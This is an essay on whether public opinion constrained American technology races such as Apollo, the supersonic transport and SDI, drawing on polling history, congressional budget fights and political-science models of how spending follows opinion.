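# Did public opinion ever constrain national technology races?

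## What would show that public opinion had constrained a technology race?

A technology race is a competition in which a government speeds up or funds a technology because it fears that a rival country will get there first. The United States ran several in the second half of the twentieth century, at great expense and often while many of its citizens were doubtful or not paying attention. Officials who defend such programmes tend to use the race argument, which is the claim that a rival will win if the programme stops. American officials now make that argument about artificial intelligence, with China as the rival. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether voters have ever overridden this argument, because an unpopular programme may have been cancelled for other reasons.

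### Four American programmes

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in orbit. Congress funded NASA's Apollo programme year by year, and the first crew landed in July 1969 and the last flew in December 1972. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, the Smithsonian historian Roger Launius (2003) attributes Kennedy's decision to the Cold War crises of the early 1960s, when spaceflight substituted for military confrontation, and finds little sign that the public asked for it.

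The supersonic transport, or SST, was an airliner designed to fly faster than sound. Kennedy launched the project in 1963, Boeing won the contract, and the federal government paid most of the development cost. Its rivals were the Anglo-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. In March 1971 the House of Representatives refused further funds, and NZPA-Reuter's wire report on the decision, *U.S. supersonic project set-back*, mentions both rivals. The Senate also refused six days later, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

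President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics soon called Star Wars, in March 1983. Under the program, the Defense Department paid for research into destroying Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, partly with weapons based in space. The research never produced the national shield that Reagan had described, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the office in charge and gave it a more modest aim.

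The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 and reached its goals in 2003, two years early. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health paid for the American share, and the National Human Genome Research Institute puts the total cost at roughly $3 billion. Of the four cases, it least resembles a race. Its backers in Washington worried about Japan in the late 1980s, but Japanese laboratories then joined the project, as did British, French, German and Chinese ones.

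### Constraint and acquiescence

Constraint here means that public opinion slowed, redirected or stopped a programme compared with what officials would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that alternative, such as the Apollo budget that a more enthusiastic public would have produced, or the missile shield that Reagan's officials would have built if no one had objected. The evidence for constraint is therefore always indirect.

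Acquiescence means putting up with a policy one does not favour, without acting against it. Launius writes that Apollo went ahead with "general acquiescence" but without wide enthusiasm. He also holds that no programme of exploration lasts long without the agreement of political leaders and at least the acquiescence of the public. So acquiescence is a kind of permission that people could in principle withdraw. A poll in which most respondents dislike a programme is compatible with both acquiescence and constraint. The difference depends on whether the people who disliked it acted, and whether officials changed course because of what those people did or might do.

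Political scientists have mostly studied this in foreign policy, where they usually find that public opinion has a limited influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Public Opinion and the Media In Foreign Policy* (2022), the general public seldom steers foreign policy directly, but it limits what presidents and Congress can do and affects how much priority they give to foreign affairs. Christopher Wyckoff's *The Constraining Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2006) reports that Richard Sobel reached a similar conclusion after studying four cases, from the Vietnam War to Bosnia. Sobel found that opinion constrains American policy on intervention but does not set it. Those cases concern intervention in foreign conflicts, by sending American forces or, in Nicaragua, by funding rebels. Funding research does not involve the country in a war, and there is no strong reason to assume that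 the public limits it in the same way.

### What a poll measures

A poll of about 1,200 randomly chosen people can estimate the views of a whole country to within roughly three percentage points, but its usefulness depends on what it measures. The Harvard political scientist Thomas Patterson, in *Public Opinion Lecture*, separates three properties of an opinion: direction (the side a person takes), intensity (how strongly the person feels) and salience (how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues). Pollsters often measure salience by asking respondents to name the country's most important problem. In Patterson's example, a person may feel strongly about genetically modified food and still rank it far below jobs and wages. Officials risk little by ignoring such an opinion.

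His main example is American gun control. More Americans have wanted stricter laws than have opposed them, at times twice as many. But opponents of control have been about twice as likely to write to an official or give money, and in most Gallup polls over two decades, 1% of respondents or fewer named gun violence as the top problem. In 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, the Senate voted down a ban on assault weapons by 60 to 40. Anyone who looked only at the direction of opinion would have predicted the opposite result. Similarly, most Americans may tell a pollster that they object to a Moon programme or a missile shield, but if few of them consider it a priority and even fewer write to their senator, the senator can vote for it and hear few complaints.

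A question-wording effect is a change in poll results caused by how the question is put, for example by naming the cost or the rival. In an invented example, a government wants to build a deep-sea research station before a neighbouring country does. A pollster asks half the sample, "Do you favour building the station?", and 62% say yes. The other half hears the same question with the words "at a cost of $300 for each household" added, and 39% say yes. The wording alone caused the difference, but supporters of the station will quote the 62% and opponents the 39%.

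Real examples are about as large. In January 2003 Pew Research Center asked Americans about military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 68% were in favour. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were. Naming an enemy can push the other way. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy; when the interviewers offered "the war on terrorism" in place of "foreign policy", 52% chose it. Both results come from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, which also describes the method behind the invented example: pollsters assign respondents at random to one wording or the other, so that any large gap between the two groups must come from the words. (Survey researchers also speak of "acquiescence bias", a habit of agreeing with whatever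 statement the interviewer reads out. It has nothing to do with acquiescence in a policy.)

Launius warns that answers about space funding are extremely sensitive to wording, and he notes that Americans generally support programmes in principle but oppose spending money on them. For a technology race, a question that states the cost is probably the better guide, because Congress votes on a sum. But such a question makes the cost more prominent than it is for voters, who never receive a separate bill for a Moon landing. Historians can also learn little about change from polls taken years apart unless the wording stayed the same.

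### How opinion reaches a decision

*Dynamic Representation*, by Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, describes two ways in which American policy comes to follow public opinion. Voters replace officeholders with people who make different policy, or officeholders work out how current opinion will affect them later, chiefly at the next election, and adjust in advance, which the paper calls rational anticipation. The electoral route is weak for a single technology programme, even though it is the obvious one, because few voters choose a president because of an aeroplane, and a winning candidate can interpret the result as a mandate for almost anything.

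An appropriation is a vote of Congress that releases public money for a purpose, usually for one year, so opponents of a programme get a new chance to block it every year. In 1970 the House passed a transport budget that included money for the SST, and the Senate voted to remove it. Negotiators from the two chambers sided with the House. The House accepted their compromise on 15 December and the Senate rejected it on 29 December, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023). Meanwhile, a series of stopgap laws funded the Department of Transportation. The plane's supporters then had to win again in the spring. Each of these stages was a veto point, a stage at which some body, such as a legislature, court or local council, can block a decision. A programme that needs money every year passes through many veto points, and its opponents need to succeed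 at only one of them.

Local opposition can stop projects that need land, such as missile batteries and laboratories. Residents may fight a project without holding any view about the race. A few thousand of them can hold up a programme that most of the country supports, and a national poll will not show their opposition.

Public opposition can also act through the courts. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead, and opponents can sue an agency that fails to do so. Judges decide these cases on the law, without regard to polls. A lawsuit therefore shows that someone cared enough to pay lawyers, but it may not show what the majority thought.

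Much of this depends on organised opposition, meaning groups that campaign, lobby, sue or protest against a programme, whatever the majority thinks. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that such groups often have more effect than the broad public because they are knowledgeable and highly motivated. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Jeffrey Knopf (2018) looks back on his own studies of American peace movements and describes several ways they worked. They could stir up the public to put pressure on politicians, build coalitions in Congress, quietly support sympathetic officials, or supply information and ideas that officials found persuasive. In his account, protest could change what governments talked about but had little influence on the details. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s never got its proposed freeze on American and Soviet arsenals, but it pressed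 the Reagan administration into arms talks earlier than the administration had intended. That counts as constraint by redirection, which we would miss if we asked only whether the movement won its demand.

Public opinion leaves the least evidence of its influence when officials anticipate it. Officials who expect a backlash may scale back a programme before polls show discontent, or never propose it. According to Wyckoff's summary, Douglas Foyle's study of presidents from Truman to Clinton found that most types of president give more weight to what opinion will be later than to what it is now. The exception is the type who thinks public input undesirable and public support unnecessary.

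Governments that anticipate public opposition may also start a race because of it. *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), 1983*, by the State Department's historians, lists a wish to silence domestic critics of defence spending among the Reagan administration's motives, since a missile shield could pass for a peace initiative. If this account is right, public unease helped to create SDI. That counts as constraint only if the shield displaced something the administration would rather have bought.

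### Telling cause from coincidence

Evidence that public opinion constrained a technology race would have to show that opinion moved before the decision. If support for a programme fell only after Congress had cut it, the fall cannot explain the cut. In *Affluence and Influence*, Martin Gilens (2012) describes comparing changes in opinion with changes in policy, using the example of whether spending on space exploration declines when public support for it declines over some period. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared the two for about 350 high-profile issues over four decades and found that policy normally moved in the same direction as opinion. But Patterson, who reports their result, adds that policy sometimes changes first, as when the changes that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 helped to alter Americans' opinions on race.

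A change in public opinion that comes before a change in policy is not enough to show that opinion constrained policy. Bruce Russett, whose work Wyckoff also summarises, described four possible relations: opinion controls policy, policymakers control opinion, neither affects the other, or each influences the other. If public support and a budget fall together, any of the four could be true, though under the third the match would be a coincidence. Officials who act in anticipation of a change in opinion will also move before it happens, so a strict test of timing would reject some true cases of constraint.

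That is a reason to ask whether decision-makers mentioned opinion. In March 1971, Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who had previously backed the SST, voted against it and explained that his mail had run heavily against the plane. This is about as direct as such evidence gets. Yet Time's *How the SST Died* also reports that friends thought his wife, who had become worried about ecological hazards, had influenced him. Politicians like to credit voters who agree with them, while some like to deny that opinion influences them at all. Wyckoff quotes a State Department official whose view was "To hell with public opinion". Private papers and memoirs are better evidence than either kind of public remark, particularly where an official admits to having wanted something else.

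The hardest test is whether cost, technical failure or expert dissent alone would have given the same result. Expert dissent means public criticism of a programme by scientists, engineers or economists with relevant knowledge. Airlines doubted the economics of the SST from early on, and many critics doubted that SDI would ever work. Even without pressure from constituents, Congress can cancel a plane that loses money or a weapon that does not work. The explanations also overlap, because voters object to cost, among other things, and often learn about it from experts. A senator who turns against a programme after an economist testifies in committee has responded to expert dissent. If the same testimony reaches the newspapers, and the senator turns only when constituents write in, public opinion was a necessary link. The record is often not good enough to tell these cases apart.

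It also helps to know whether the rival changed course. If both countries abandon the same technology at about the same time, and one of them is a dictatorship with little need to please voters, the likelier cause is something common to both, such as expense or physics. If the United States stops while the rival continues, the argument for racing did not prevail there, and public opinion becomes a serious possible explanation. The rival may also disappear, which matters for SDI in particular. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, which is enough to explain why a shield against it looked less urgent afterwards, even without a shift in American opinion.

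Four American programmes, chosen because they are famous, make a small and uneven sample. They are not independent, since Apollo and the SST competed for money in the same years, under the same presidents and during the Vietnam War. All four depended on a Congress that votes funds annually and can defy the president, which the British and French governments that built Concorde did not have to contend with. Pollsters asked about the Moon throughout the 1960s, but far less often about the genome. Choosing famous programmes probably also biases the sample against finding constraint, because it omits any that officials dropped in draft when they expected trouble from voters.

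## Why did Apollo go ahead when most Americans doubted it was worth the cost?

In most 1960s polls of Americans about a Moon landing, opponents outnumbered supporters. Congress still paid for six landings. But it kept cutting NASA's budget from the mid-1960s, and by 1972 the government had cancelled three more landings and rejected a plan to go to Mars. Public opinion did not stop the race, but it might have contributed to these cutbacks.

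### A contest that America could win

When Kennedy became president in January 1961, the government had no approved plan to land anyone on the Moon. A panel of scientists had told President Eisenhower a month earlier that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the Apollo spacecraft. Someone at the briefing brought up Queen Isabella, who paid for Columbus's voyages. Eisenhower replied that he "was not about to hock his jewels", and he left Apollo out of his last budget.

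Kennedy's advisers had similar doubts, according to the space historian John Logsdon in *Project Apollo*. Before the inauguration, the Harvard professor Richard Neustadt asked Kennedy whether the United States should get out of a race it was likely to keep losing and spend the money on something more useful. In March, James Webb, the new head of NASA, wanted the Apollo money restored. Kennedy gave him an extra $114 million for rockets but nothing for the spacecraft, and expected to revisit the question at the end of the year.

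On 12 April the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Two days later Kennedy met his advisers and heard that catching up might take a crash programme costing as much as $40 billion. On 17 April, CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to start an uprising against Fidel Castro, but the invasion collapsed within days. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that nobody could measure the effect of this defeat on the space decision, but he was sure it had one. American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* quotes him as saying that Kennedy "felt some pressure to get something else in the foreground".

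On 20 April Kennedy sent Vice President Johnson a memorandum asking whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win", and officials assessed the candidates he listed. Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, ruled out a space laboratory for several people because the Soviets had already shown that they could build one. He thought the United States had a chance of being first to fly people around the Moon. Wernher von Braun, who ran NASA's rocket development, thought it had an excellent chance of landing people there first. A landing would need a rocket about ten times as capable as anything the Soviets had, so they would have to start from nearly the same place as the Americans. On 8 May Webb and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended a landing before the end of the decade. They justified the expense on grounds of national prestige,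 and called such projects "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May.

Public opinion affected the decision mainly through alarm about the Soviets. Logsdon writes that both the public and Congress demanded a response to Gagarin, while CBS News describes lawmakers and the media as "reflecting public opinion -- or, perhaps, fueling it". Either way, the alarm made some response likely, but not a Moon landing in particular. According to Logsdon (2019), in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, Kennedy mainly wanted to impress people abroad. In his reply of 28 April, which American Spacecraft reproduces, Johnson wrote that Americans "should be given the facts" about the race and told of the government's determination to lead in it. He was proposing to inform them of a policy, not to ask whether they would pay for it.

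When Gallup asked about a moon landing and included the price in the question, 33% were in favour and 58% against. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025) places this poll just after Kennedy's announcement, too late to have influenced him, though it could have influenced Congress. Congress still added $549 million to NASA's budget, quickly and with little opposition. Together with the March increase, this raised the agency's funds by 89% in a single year.

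Some histories describe a more supportive public. *An Assessment of the Decision*, from American Spacecraft, says Kennedy's commitment met with "overwhelming support". Logsdon's article in Issues in Science and Technology, *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, also describes widespread political and public support in 1961 and 1962, and links it to enthusiasm for the first American astronauts. Congress certainly supported the programme, but members of the public could cheer the astronauts and still object to the cost.

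### What the polls measured

Pollsters asked about Apollo in several different ways, with some questions mentioning the cost and others the Soviet Union. Historians often quote the results as if they all measured the same thing. Most of the figures below come from Launius, Gallup's own articles, an essay in The New Atlantis, and a review in HuffPost of the Roper Center's polling archive.

| Date | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
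|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Sending a man to the Moon, with the price stated | 33% for, 58% against | Pessimists Archive |
| 1964 | Going "all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon | 26% agreed, 66% thought it "not too important" | The New Atlantis |
| 1965 | Doing everything possible to be first, regardless of cost | 39% agreed | Gallup |
| October 1965 | Government spending on sending astronauts to the Moon | More than half in favour | Launius |
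| 1967 | Whether the space programme was worth $4 billion a year | 54% no, about a third yes | HuffPost |
| 1967 | Landing a man on the Moon, with no price stated | 43% for, 46% against | HuffPost |
| July 1969 | Whether the landing was worth the expense | 53% yes | Launius |
| April 1970 | Whether the landing was worth $4 billion a year for nine years | 39% yes, 56% no | The New Atlantis |

In 1967, Harris found Americans almost evenly divided on the landing, and support for the programme was about ten percentage points lower when the interviewer mentioned a cost of $4 billion a year. Approval could be much higher when money wasn't mentioned. Marist Poll cites a 1969 General Electric survey in which 68% approved of the attempt to send a man into space.

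Launius uses these polls to dispute a belief he often met among his colleagues at NASA, that the agency would prosper again if it regained the popularity it had in the 1960s. He concludes that it was never that popular. In his data, 45% to 60% of Americans thought throughout the decade that the government was spending too much on space. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only once, at the time of the first landing. Even then the figure was 53%, though he considers the landing perhaps the most momentous event in human history.

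The conclusion holds up, but he overstates some of the evidence. He writes that a majority opposed paying to send astronauts to the Moon in virtually every poll, yet in 1967 opponents led by only three points and made up less than half. He also writes that majorities consistently thought Apollo was not worth the cost before 1969, but The New Atlantis reports a 1965 Harris poll in which more people thought the space programme was worth $4 billion a year than thought it was not. It would be safer to say that opponents usually outnumbered supporters than that most Americans were opposed.

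His claim that Americans accepted the level of funding is harder to defend. He puts support for the status quo at about 80% since 1965, apart from a dip in the early 1970s. By his own account, though, a third of the country wanted to cut the space budget in the summer of 1965 and 16% wanted to increase it. That leaves about half, including people with no opinion, so even counting those who wanted more money, support was at most two-thirds. Over the next three and a half years the share in favour of cuts rose to 40%. These figures are consistent with most Americans not yet demanding cuts, but not with 80% being content. The third who wanted cuts in 1965 are also hard to reconcile with the 45% to 60% who said that the government spent "too much", unless the wording explains the difference. Many respondents were probably guessing about the sum. In 1997, Americans on average put NASA's share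 of federal spending at 20%, when it was less than 1%.

Most Americans supported the Moon programme in October 1965, during a good year for NASA. Its two-man Gemini flights were succeeding one after another, and in June the astronaut Edward White had floated outside his capsule. Three weeks after his spacewalk, Gallup found that 47% of Americans thought the United States was ahead in space research and 24% thought Russia was. In 1961 the two countries had tied at 38% each. Support for the programme seems to have been highest when Americans thought they were ahead, which suggests that fear of losing was not the main source of that support.

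The race argument did persuade some people. When Harris asked in 1967 whether respondents would favour continuing the programme at its current rate if the Russians were not in space, 60% said they would oppose it, six points more than the 54% who thought it not worth $4 billion a year. The New Atlantis essay concludes that the rivalry raised support slightly. The true effect is probably larger, because the question about the Russians did not mention the price, and that omission ought to have made the programme more popular.

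Still, few Americans cared much about winning. Harris asked people in 1965 to choose their top three priorities for the government, and 4% picked reaching the Moon before Russia. In another question that year, Harris asked whether they would rather spend the $4 billion on Apollo or on each of several other uses, and between 51% and 58% preferred each alternative, including 57% for desalinating sea water. In 1970, a year after the landing, 70% of the readers the Philadelphia *Sunday Bulletin* surveyed could not name the first man to walk on the Moon. In Patterson's terms, the direction of opinion was mildly against Apollo and its salience was very low, so most members of Congress could vote for it without much risk.

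### The budget fight of 1963

Officials began to worry about public opinion in 1963, two years after the decision, by which time Apollo had critics on both the left and the right. Eisenhower called the race to the Moon "nuts". Many Republicans wanted the money for military projects in orbits nearer the Earth, while liberals and prominent scientists thought it should go to more urgent needs at home. Opponents called the programme a "moondoggle", after "boondoggle", a wasteful public project. A majority of astronomers in one poll also opposed the mission, according to Pessimists Archive.

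"I'm not that interested in space," Kennedy told Webb and his budget advisers in a recorded meeting in November 1962. The only justification for such "fantastic expenditures", in his view, was to beat the Soviets after starting behind them. In a second recording, made on 18 September 1963 and released by the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library (2011), he expected to go into the 1964 campaign defending a programme that had achieved nothing spectacular for a year and a half. Surveys a year earlier, he said, had shown it to be a much bigger political asset, but "right now space has lost a lot of its glamour". Webb agreed that this was a real problem and said he was not sure the country felt strongly about the programme.

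Kennedy admitted to NASA administrator James Webb in private that public opinion bothered him, a kind of evidence historians usually lack. He responded by looking for a better argument. Putting a man on the Moon "really is a stunt", he said, unless the government could show it had a military use, and he thought national security would be easier to defend to the public than prestige. He asked Webb whether instruments could do the same job more cheaply, and Webb said no. Near the end of the conversation he told Webb, "We got to hold this thing".

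Two days later, in a speech at the United Nations, Kennedy asked why countries should compete to reach the Moon first, and proposed a joint expedition with the Soviets. Soviet acceptance would have changed Apollo more than anything else that happened to it, but it is unclear whether public doubt pushed Kennedy to make the offer. The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo* quotes his close adviser Theodore Sorensen, who said in 1964 that Kennedy was reluctant to keep increasing the spending, but that Sorensen did not know how much this had motivated the offer. Sorensen also gave a diplomatic explanation. The United States had been too far behind to bargain in 1961, but by 1963 it had roughly caught up, and relations had improved after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban treaty.

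The dates support the diplomatic explanation. Kennedy had suggested a joint landing to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in June 1961, when the programme was days old, and he raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador in August 1963, before the taped conversation with Webb. Logsdon thinks the rising cost and the criticism also mattered. That seems right, but they probably made Kennedy keener on an idea he already had.

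The offer did not help Apollo in Congress. *Managing America to the Moon*, political scientist Lambright's account of how NASA held its supporters together, describes critics who already wanted to cut the agency's budget and reacted badly to the speech. If the two countries could go together, there was less reason to hurry. Congress gave NASA about $5.1 billion, roughly 10% less than Kennedy had requested, though still more than the year before. At the September meeting, Kennedy had estimated that a cut to $5.15 billion would delay the landing by a year, and Webb had replied that the delay would be at least that long.

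The nearest thing to a constraint during the race was a one-year delay, and it is doubtful how much of that came from the public. The members of Congress who pressed for the cut objected to the budget, to the neglect of military space projects and to Kennedy, and none of these objections depended on what voters thought about the Moon. Public indifference made the cut easier, because no one was likely to lose a seat for trimming NASA.

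Kennedy ordered three reviews of Apollo in 1963. In the last, officials considered slowing the programme, abandoning the landing while continuing to build the big Saturn V rocket, or cancelling everything, and recommended staying on course. They finished on 29 November, a week after Kennedy's assassination, and by then Apollo had become a memorial to him. Logsdon thinks Kennedy would probably have accepted the recommendation.

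By that time Kennedy also had reason to doubt that the Soviets were trying to land on the Moon. Several advisers had warned him that they had no evidence of a Soviet landing programme, and in mid-1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell said publicly that there was no such programme. The Soviets had started work on a large rocket but had not decided to send it to the Moon, and CIA analysts did not identify its launch site until the spring of 1964. Kennedy kept talking about a race in public. Logsdon considers this politically expedient, since support for Apollo would have been far harder to keep up without a Soviet threat.

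### Who defended the money

Apollo's supporters were fewer than its opponents but had much more at stake. Webb believed the programme would need political support for a decade, and he used the months after Kennedy's speech to build it. By the end of 1961 NASA had awarded the main contracts for the rocket, the spacecraft and the guidance system to firms and a university in different parts of the country. It put its new centre for human spaceflight near Houston, the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled its budget. Webb also funded doctoral fellowships in universities, partly because scientists had accused NASA of taking talent from other work. He often pointed out that 90% to 95% of Apollo spending went outside the government. At its height the programme employed about 400,000 people.

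Lambright argues that NASA could justify these choices on technical grounds and that they also created a coalition. The result resembles Patterson's gun control example. A contractor with a plant in a senator's state had a strong reason to write to that senator, while a voter who thought $4 billion a year was too much had no particular reason to.

The coalition behind Apollo survived its worst moment, a fire in January 1967 that killed three astronauts in their capsule on the launch pad. The press, which had treated NASA as a model of efficiency, turned on it, but Congress agreed to wait until NASA had investigated itself. Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Senate's space committee and had long been hostile to NASA's administrator, James Webb, looked for evidence that would force Webb out. Anderson's mail later helped to turn him against the SST. The hearings dealt with poor workmanship and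 how the capsule's builder had won its contract, and had petered out by the summer. A Harris poll the same year found that 54% thought the space programme was not worth its cost, so anyone in Congress who wanted to stop Apollo could have cited both the fire and public opinion. The first Saturn V flew that November.

The best-known protest came on 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 left for the Moon, when Ralph Abernathy led a march of poor families, with mules and a wagon, to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Abernathy had succeeded Martin Luther King as head of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation. He argued that a country that could send men to the Moon could also feed its hungry. Thomas Paine, who had taken over from Webb as head of NASA, met him and said that if cancelling the launch would solve those problems, he would cancel it. Abernathy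 said he would pray for the astronauts, and Paine arranged for some of the marchers to watch the launch.

Abernathy's argument was probably the most widely shared objection to Apollo. Launius finds that most Americans would have spent money on pollution, job training and poverty before human spaceflight, and he quotes *Newsweek* on how the war in Vietnam and the state of the cities made space travel seem "an embarrassing national self-indulgence". But the marchers did not try to stop the launch. By then the rocket was on the pad and most of the money had been spent, so there was little left to stop. Apollo never faced the kind of organised campaign that environmental groups soon mounted against the SST.

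### The cuts after the peak

NASA's budget peaked four years before the landing. Congress appropriated $5.25 billion for fiscal year 1965, when NASA accounted for 4.3% of federal spending, according to Hsu's *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*. Appropriations fell to about $4 billion for 1969 and $3.3 billion for 1972. Prices rose by roughly a third between 1965 and 1972, so NASA's budget shrank by about half in real terms.

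Some of this fall was planned. On the 1963 tape Webb tells Kennedy that NASA needs strong support in 1964 and 1965 "to get over the hump and then the expenditures will drop". Rockets and launch pads cost most while engineers are developing and building them. Apollo itself got the money it needed, and Lambright finds that complacency after the Gemini successes did not harm its funding. The complacency did harm projects that needed to start in the mid-1960s to be ready after the landing. President Johnson kept putting off decisions about them, and late in 1966 he agreed only to a modest programme that would keep the production lines open.

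Johnson supported Apollo, but he was also paying for the Vietnam War and his Great Society programmes against poverty while inflation was rising. These pressures explain the timing of the cuts to NASA's budget better than public opinion does. Opinion cannot by itself explain the cuts because it was about the same in 1961, when Congress nearly doubled the budget, as in 1967, when Congress was cutting it. In polls that included a price in the question, about a third of Americans were in favour and between 54% and 58% were against in both years.

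Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, made the larger decisions. NASA asked him to approve a big space station and then human missions to Mars in the 1980s. He refused, declaring that spending on space must take its place "within a rigorous system of national priorities". In 1969 and 1970, according to Logsdon, the White House cancelled the last three planned Moon landings. In 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, a reusable vehicle that would carry people only as far as Earth orbit.

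Public opinion did come before these decisions. Gallup asked Americans between 24 and 29 July 1969, the week the Apollo 11 astronauts came home, whether the United States should set money aside for a landing on Mars. Even then, when the public seemed most likely to want more, only 39% were in favour and 53% were against. Launius argues that elected leaders will not send people to Mars with such lukewarm support unless a crisis compels them. The Moon decision supports his argument, since Kennedy faced a crisis and Nixon did not.

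Logsdon gives more weight to the end of the race. He argues that Kennedy's deadline had supplied the momentum, and that once the United States had met it, there was no comparable reason to continue. This could also explain why the cuts began years before the landing, since Americans had thought they were ahead since 1965. Lambright writes that Johnson and many others believed this while the Soviet programme seemed to be in trouble. In 1968 classified intelligence suggested that the Soviet programme had revived. Partly for that reason, and partly because the lunar module was late, NASA's managers sent Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, earlier than planned, but Congress did not respond with more money.

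The war, inflation and the fading of the rivalry seem to explain most of the cuts, while public opinion allowed them. Public acquiescence had let Kennedy and Johnson spend the money, and it let Nixon stop, because people who had never been eager for the landings were unlikely to punish him for cancelling some of them. If Apollo had been as popular as people later remembered, he would have faced a harder choice. Scholars have used several decades of NASA appropriations to test whether budgets follow opinion more closely over longer periods.

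Nixon's choice of the Shuttle also suggests that he was not simply giving the public what it wanted. In 1973, after NASA's budget had fallen by about half in real terms and Moon landings had ended, 59% of Americans told the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, that the country was still spending too much on space. Nixon still kept sending astronauts up. NASA's employees, its contractors and politicians from the regions between Texas and Florida where Apollo had built its centres wanted the work to continue, and Logsdon credits them with sustaining the space programme after presidents lost interest in ambitious goals.

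## Do space and defence budgets follow public opinion?

The Apollo budget rose and fell only once, and too many things influenced it to show how much public opinion contributed. Political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of opinion by comparing polls with appropriations over many years or across many congressional districts. They have found that American defence spending responds to opinion to some degree, but the evidence for NASA is much weaker.

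### The thermostat

A pollster who asks whether the government spends too much or too little on something is asking for a comparison. The answer depends on how much people would like it to spend and also on how much it already spends, so support for "more" can fall when nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, built a model on this point. A thermostat calls for heat while the room is colder than its setting, and stops calling once the room is warm. In the model, the public treats spending in the same way:

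Rₜ = P∗ₜ − Pₜ

Here t is the year, P is the actual level of spending, and P∗ is the level the public would prefer. P∗ is the median preference, so half the public wants more than that and half wants less. Wlezien does not assume that people have a figure in mind. R is the relative preference, meaning how much more spending people want than they are getting, or how much less if R is negative.

The other half of the model concerns officials. In its simplest form it is:

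ΔPₜ = g × Rₜ₋₁

Officials who follow public opinion change spending each year to close some of the previous year's gap between what people wanted to spend and what the government spent. If they close none of the gap, they ignore opinion, and if they close all of it, they give people everything they wanted, a year late. *Dynamics of Representation* (Wlezien 1996) examined both whether American defence spending responds to public opinion and whether opinion responds to spending.

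In an invented example, the public wants to spend $100 billion a year on missiles, the government spends $60 billion, and officials close half the gap each year. In year 4 the rival country signs a treaty, and the public's preferred spending drops to $75 billion.

| Year | Preferred level (P∗) | Actual level (P) | Relative preference (R) | Change in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | +40 | +20 |
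| 2 | 100 | 80 | +20 | +10 |
| 3 | 100 | 90 | +10 | +5 |
| 4 | 75 | 95 | −20 | −10 |
| 5 | 75 | 85 | −10 | −5 |

Between years 1 and 3 the demand for more falls by three-quarters, although the amount people want doesn't change until year 4. Someone who saw only the polls might conclude that the public was already turning against missiles.

To test the model, Wlezien used the General Social Survey, in which respondents say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" and called the result net support. No survey measures P∗ directly, so for defence he substituted the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it.

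Between 1977 and 1991, each 1% rise in US defence appropriations, after inflation, lowered net public support for further increases by 2.7 percentage points. Each one-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raised that support by about 0.7 points the same year and 0.6 the next. Fifteen years is a short series, but the result hardly changes without 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. The estimates also imply that, with US-Soviet relations unchanged, Americans wanted real defence spending to grow by about 4% a year.

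Hostility to a rival therefore made people want to spend more on defence. A growing sense of Soviet threat also reduced net support for spending on health, education and other social programmes. But when Americans became more optimistic about the economy and wanted more social spending, they did not want less defence spending. This is some of the best statistical evidence that the race argument can persuade the public.

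The public's response to spending was much weaker outside defence. A 1% rise in total social spending lowered net support by only about 0.2 points, and people mostly reacted to the total rather than to individual programmes. The model worked poorly for space exploration, crime and foreign aid. Wlezien's explanation is that people knew and cared less about these budgets, so they did not notice when Congress changed them.

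According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of which way policy is moving. Wlezien had found no effect of the president's party in 1995, but *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) found that people wanted less social spending under a Democrat and more under a Republican, regardless of how the budget changed. The study covered four kinds of social spending from 1973 to 2019 and confirmed that people also react to the total.

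The Biden years fit the thermostatic model badly. The political science website Good Authority pointed out in October 2025 that support for government services stayed at a historic high from 2020 to 2024, and rose slightly, despite a surge in federal spending. Under the model, support should have fallen. These results concern social programmes, where the response was already weak, and do not overturn the findings on defence, but they suggest that a model fitted to the Cold War may not hold for every period or subject.

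### Defence votes under Reagan

Wlezien's 1995 results show how the public reacts to budgets. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, used the Reagan administration's first defence budget to show that Congress reacts to the public. During the 1980 election campaign, the American National Election Study asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale, from cutting defence spending greatly to increasing it greatly. Bartels scored the answers from −3 to +3 and averaged them within 108 congressional districts. In 107 of these, the average respondent wanted an increase.

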